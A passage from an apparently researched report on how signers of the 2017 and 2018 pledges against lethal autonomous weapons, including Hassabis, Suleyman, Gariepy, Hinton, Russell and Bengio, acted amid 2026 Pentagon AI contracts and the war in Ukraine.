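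If the account is accurate, Hassabis had a detailed alternative before the deal and delegated it. The account doesn't show whether he read the alternative or what he said to Pichai. Turner had also lobbied Dean. He guesses from the final terms that Dean never threatened to resign, since a threat from someone so important should have won at least one binding limit. The guess is shaky because the Pentagon was demanding the same standard from every company, so a threat might have failed.

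Turner also quotes a passage from *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, in which Hassabis explains why he stopped seeking formal guarantees from Google. Hassabis says that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch," and that principles fixed years ahead tend to set the wrong limits. He thinks it better to earn trust and take part when decisions are made. The April agreement was a hard test of that approach, and no one has reported that it set a binding limit on autonomous weapons. It is not known whether Hassabis argued for one.

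Hassabis and Google DeepMind both signed the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which binds him more tightly than the 2017 letter does. The laboratory later supplied the models for a deal whose limits Google cannot enforce. The customer had just punished another company for insisting on enforceable limits. Supplying models on these terms comes close to supporting such weapons, although nobody has shown that the military put Gemini into one. Turner argues that a signer in this position should explain how staying fits the pledge, say openly that he no longer holds to it, or resign. Hassabis does not seem to have given such an explanation.

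Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, which lets him concentrate on science (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, suggested to The Verge that the Pentagon deal may have contributed and that Hassabis may have personally opposed it. This is an outsider's speculation, which Hassabis has not confirmed.

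### Suleyman at Microsoft

Suleyman had left Google in 2022, before these events. DeepMind placed him on leave in 2019 amid complaints about his management style, for which he has since apologized, and he then held a policy and product post at Google. He co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI in 2022 and moved to Microsoft in March 2024 to run Microsoft AI, the division behind its Copilot assistant.

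Microsoft was already a large military supplier when Suleyman arrived. It had won a share of the same $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract as Google in 2022, and its military customers mostly buy cloud services, which Suleyman doesn't run. Its president, Brad Smith, had also spoken about AI weapons, saying in 2023 that people must stay in control of powerful AI so that nobody can use it as a weapon (Taylor (2023), in *Microsoft president Brad Smith warns A.I. could be weaponized*).

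In the best-known episode linking Suleyman to military work, an employee, Ibtihal Aboussad, interrupted his presentation of Copilot at Microsoft's 50th anniversary event on 4 April 2025 to protest the company's sales to the Israeli military. Aboussad called him a war profiteer and told him to "stop using AI for genocide." Reuters' *Microsoft AI CEO's remarks interrupted by pro-Palestinian protester* reports that he answered, "I hear your protest, thank you." Microsoft fired two employees who had interrupted the celebration, according to a group representing the workers (Fortune (2025)). In May the company acknowledged supplying AI services for the war in Gaza but said it had found no evidence that the military had used them to target or harm people there, Fortune (2025) reported.

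Microsoft later cut off some services to Israel's defense ministry, after the Guardian reported that the services might be supporting mass surveillance. In a December interview with Bloomberg (2025), Suleyman defended that decision, praised the Guardian's reporting and said the Israeli military had clearly broken Microsoft's terms of service. But he was describing a company decision about surveillance, and he didn't claim to have made it.

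Turner notes that in 2026 Microsoft, unlike Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon. Microsoft was also one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's 1 May announcement of agreements on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described them as support for "all lawful use cases." A company can believe that the government shouldn't punish a supplier for refusing terms and still accept those terms itself. Any part Suleyman had in either decision is not public.

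Suleyman's own view of autonomous weapons since 2018 is hard to find. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he and Bhaskar argued for containing AI and synthetic biology through regulation, better technical safety and new forms of ownership and accountability. That is compatible with a weapons treaty but isn't a call for one. He told Fortune (2025) that speeding up AI development, within the limits of safety, is "critical for the West in general," and in September 2026 he urged the leading laboratories to coordinate and disclose their models' capabilities to third parties (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). Neither statement is about weapons. This record contains no good evidence that he broke his 2018 promise or turned against a treaty, though he has been much quieter on the subject than he reportedly was at DeepMind.

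He came closest to stating a policy on military customers in the Bloomberg interview, where he said the most Microsoft can do is audit its systems and quickly remove anyone who breaks its terms. In the Israeli case, journalists found the problem after Microsoft had said it had no evidence of one. Neither journalists nor Microsoft's auditors are likely to see much on a classified network.

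## The other signers: robot makers, smaller AI companies and researchers

Musk, Hassabis and Suleyman are three of the roughly 137 people on the current list of signers. A few of the others were open about their military ties. The Future of Life Institute lists Alain Garnier of France as the founder of ARISEM, "acquired by Thales." Thales is a large French defense contractor. Junyang Woon of Singapore gave his former post as a naval warfare officer alongside the name of a robotics company.

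These ties are slight. Garnier was also running a different company, Jamespot, and selling a business to a defense contractor is very different from building weapons. Woon presumably thought naval experience made the signature somewhat more credible. Still, the presence of both among the signers makes it harder to read the letter as a vow to stay away from armed forces.

The cases below cover only some of the signers. Founders of GoodAI, Promobot, Gridbots, Neurala, Matroid, UBTECH and Element AI also signed, but this section does not establish whether those companies later took defense work.

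### Clearpath's promise and its military customers

Ryan Gariepy, the first to sign the 2017 letter, had been arguing against autonomous weapons for three years while his company sold robots to armed forces. He co-founded Clearpath Robotics in Canada in 2009. The company's name comes from its original aim of building robots to clear mines, according to The New Atlantis (2015), which reported on his talk at the UN. By 2014 it had 56 employees, and its clients included the Canadian and US defense departments.

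That August, Clearpath promised not to make killer robots. Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) reproduces the statement, which Gariepy drafted, and says Clearpath was believed to be the first company to make such a pledge. Gariepy defined killer robots as systems "where a human does not make the final decision" to take a potentially lethal action, and called for a worldwide ban on them.

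Gariepy conceded that a computer might make fewer rash decisions than a frightened soldier. But he argued that a robot would not step in against an inhumane order, and that computers would be unable for the foreseeable future to judge whether a target was legitimate or an attack proportionate. He also expected that owning such weapons would lead people to value human life less. Progress in AI since 2014 has probably weakened his argument about judgment the most. Today's language models refuse some orders, but this offers little protection when a military customer can have the safety settings changed, as Google's classified contract reportedly allows.

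In the same statement, Clearpath said it would continue to supply its military clients with autonomous systems, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. It therefore publicly separated autonomous weapons from other military work three years before the founders' letter. Gariepy had already written an explicit promise, and the letter he signed in 2017 contains nothing like it, which bears on whether that letter implied one.

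Clearpath doesn't seem to have changed course since. When Gariepy signed the letter, Clearpath Robotics (2017) announced it proudly and listed the military among its markets, along with mining and agriculture. Rockwell Automation, an American maker of industrial machinery, bought the company in 2023 for a reported $600 million. Rockwell Automation's announcement of the completed purchase still listed the military as a market, as did a press release from Clearpath Robotics (2025). Gariepy is now Rockwell's vice-president of robotics and chairs the Canadian Robotics Council. In BetaKit's *Q&A* he discussed both killer robots and Canada's defense strategy.

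A list of markets doesn't show what the customers bought or how they used it. Reconnaissance is the most awkward item, because an unarmed robot that finds people for someone else to shoot is still part of an attack. Clearpath's definition allows this if a person makes the final decision. Its chief executive, Matt Rendall, went further in 2017, when he said everyone had a responsibility to define policy "against lethal use of the technology." Critics could fairly ask how military reconnaissance fits with that remark, but he was commenting on policy, and the company's promise was narrower.

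### The 2022 promise on general-purpose robots

In October 2022 Clearpath accepted a stricter limit. Together with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics, it pledged not to put weapons on its "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or help others do so. Business Wire's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) contains the full pledge, which also covers the companies' software. The companies said they would review how customers intended to use the robots "when possible" and look into technical features that might reduce the risk.

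The immediate worry was armed robots built by amateurs. *Is it too early to worry about killer robots?* (Oreskovic, 2022) describes videos people had posted of homemade armed robots, including a four-legged machine with an automatic rifle on its back that someone in Russia had apparently built. The companies had been debating the problem among themselves for about a year, according to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022).

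Unlike the 2018 pledge, the 2022 promise rules out guns that a person fires by remote control, which Clearpath's 2014 statement would also have allowed. But the 2022 promise covers only a certain class of robot, and the companies added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves. They could also still sell unarmed robots to armies.

Only two of the six companies, Clearpath and Open Robotics, had a founder on the 2017 list. Brian Gerkey of Open Robotics signed under the company's earlier name, Open Source Robotics. The list has no founder of Boston Dynamics, Agility, ANYbotics or Unitree. Boston Dynamics began with US military funding and designed machines for the battlefield, then turned to civilian customers years before it made the promise. That is the opposite of the shift that critics of the signers describe.

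Unitree has had the most trouble since the letter. The Hangzhou company sells cheap robot dogs and held over 60 percent of the world market for four-legged robots by 2023, according to Sun's *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (2026). In May 2024 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV posted a video showing Unitree's robots, which the research firm Kharon discusses in describing the Chinese military's use of them. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese companies with direct or indirect ties to the country's military. The listing brings no immediate sanctions, but it bars the Pentagon from contracting with the company directly, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*.

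None of this proves that Unitree armed a robot or knowingly helped anyone else to. The listing is a judgment by a rival government, and "indirect ties" could be close or remote. Austin Wang told Kharon that new Chinese rules on military information barred Unitree from disclosing what it knew about military use of its robots. But Unitree's promise to review customers "when possible" can't achieve much when it sells its consumer models on Amazon. Military use of commercial robots is the repurposing that the founders warned about in 2017, but Unitree is not one of their reversals, because its founder, Wang Xingxing, is not on the list of signers.

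### Hinton and the argument from Ukraine

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, has changed his mind more openly than the other signers discussed here. He had long opposed military uses of AI and left the United States in the 1980s partly because the military funded so much AI research there. In 2023 he warned that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians, and suggested an agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention as a first step (Fortune, 2023). Two years later he said he was "very disappointed" that Google had gone back on its promise about military AI. In September 2025 he signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signers wanted an international agreement to prohibit some uses of AI, including lethal autonomous weapons.

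In an NBC News interview published on 9 June 2026, Hinton said of military AI: "I think it's more complicated than I used to think." In 2023 he had pictured Ukraine as the victim of intelligent weapons, but now he used it as an example of why a country might need them. *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI's role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Ukraine is surviving because of drones" and reports his view that it is difficult to argue that one country should do without a technology on which modern war depends.

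In the reported remarks, Hinton called the situation "a mess", remained worried about where the technology might lead, and said that only public pressure would rein in the big AI companies. He did not say that machines should choose whom to kill. Human pilots fly most of Ukraine's drones, and neither the 2015 nor the 2017 letter opposed drones whose pilots choose the target. So Hinton has given up some of his objection to military AI in general, but that objection was broader than either letter's. It is less clear whether he would still sign a call for a ban, since the same reasoning could easily extend to autonomous drones if Ukraine came to depend on them.

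Some Ukrainians already make that extension. In The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots*, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who is trying to hand as much of the fighting as possible to machines, said that "only autonomous weapons can ensure" the world's security. The argument is based on need. A country fighting a larger invader is short of soldiers, and jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone may be the only one that gets through. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents a country at war as choosing between survival and ethics.

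New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported that, according to a senior figure in Ukraine's defense industry, Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones about two years earlier, setting them to destroy anything in a given area. If the account is accurate, somebody has already built and used the weapon that the founders hoped to prevent. However, one person's account of one test is thin evidence for widespread use. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that the two organizations had not confirmed any use on the battlefield when they appealed for new rules in August 2026.

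Other accounts are much less cautious. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* refers to daily casualties from autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) introduces an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow by saying that AI increasingly directs weapons with minimal human oversight. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. A drone that steers itself over the last few hundred meters toward a tank its pilot picked is partly autonomous, but a person chose the target. If such drones count as autonomous weapons, then autonomous weapons are widespread at the front.

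Those who still want a treaty can accept most of what Hinton says. In August, the UN and the Red Cross focused on the "autonomous targeting of humans by machines" rather than calling for a blanket ban. They described such targeting as a moral red line that the world was dangerously close to crossing. A treaty limited to that would let Ukraine keep its piloted drones, and would also apply to Russia if Russia joined. The argument from Ukraine is mainly against giving up a weapon alone, which the founders never asked any country to do.

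In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called on states to start negotiating a protocol. The difficulty is that a protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, and Russia might not. Even signing might not help much. When Hinton proposed using the chemical weapons treaty as a model, Fortune pointed out that the treaty had not stopped what investigators found were likely chlorine and sarin attacks on civilians in Syria.

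Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who called for a treaty when he signed in 2017, and his co-writers argued in IEEE Spectrum that the historical record contradicts the claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive. They called it "at best, wishful thinking" to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. Their argument is about the long run, when many states and armed groups could have cheap autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine doesn't refute that argument, though the argument doesn't help Ukraine this year.

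Some opponents of a ban don't rely on Ukraine for their arguments. Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons* mentions a roboticist who thinks autonomous weapons kill more discriminately than scared soldiers do, a possibility Gariepy acknowledged in 2014. It also cites a philosopher who argues that robots would spare young people the moral burden of killing. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, rejects both arguments. He calls weapons under AI control "morally repugnant" and says the decision to take a life must always remain human. If he is right, killing more discriminately would not make these weapons acceptable. But someone who mainly wants fewer civilian deaths would need to know how the weapons perform, and there is very little public evidence on that.

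### Russell, Bengio and the Pentagon's deadline

Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher who signed in 2017, did not supply models or robots to the Pentagon in any of these episodes. Alex Turner complains that they said too little when it mattered. Turner, who once worked in Russell's laboratory, is the former Google DeepMind scientist who tried to stop Google's classified deal.

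On 25 February 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to drop its limits, Turner attended a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit whose steering committee Russell chairs. Turner asked Bengio for a public statement backing Anthropic and opposing unregulated killer robots. Bengio told him to send an email, and Bengio's office later replied, without giving a reason, that he would not make a statement.

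According to Turner, Russell agreed to help. At the closing session, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said the association would probably poll its members on whether to take a position. Mark Nitzberg, its interim executive director, told Turner that Russell would sign a statement for the association if two-thirds of members agreed, and would otherwise sign one personally. Turner paid the $75 membership fee so that he could vote. The poll never took place, no statement appeared, and Nitzberg refunded the fee.

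Even onstage, Russell said less than Turner had hoped. Asked about Google and OpenAI, he said that taking the same stand as Anthropic seemed to be "up to them." He defended a company's right to refuse such work without being destroyed for it, but he did not urge the other companies to refuse. His position was surprisingly mild for someone who had campaigned against these weapons for over a decade, though the 2017 letter also left companies to decide for themselves.

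Turner thinks that Russell, after years as the loudest voice against autonomous weapons, went quiet at the first real conflict over the military use of modern AI. The closest thing to an explanation comes from Nitzberg, who gave several reasons in private exchanges that Turner summarized, including the shortage of time before the deadline and the fact that Anthropic had already announced its own refusal. The first reason is partly fair, since Russell had said a poll would depend on time. But Anthropic's lawsuit continued for weeks and Google did not sign for another two months, so the association could have acted later. The reason about Anthropic is odd, because a company that has just defied the Pentagon needs support more than one that hasn't decided.

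A statement from Russell or Bengio might have changed nothing. Google signed in April despite protests from its employees, and the Pentagon could have turned to other suppliers. Their silence also did not breach the 2017 letter. Both had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines five months before the conference, and there is no sign that either had stopped wanting international rules.

Over the next two months, Turner wrote to Nitzberg many times with a smaller request, which is harder to explain away. He suggested that Russell could contact senior people at Google privately, without publicly opposing the administration, and said that even an introduction would help. Turner says he received no reply to his message of 30 March, sent four weeks before Google signed.
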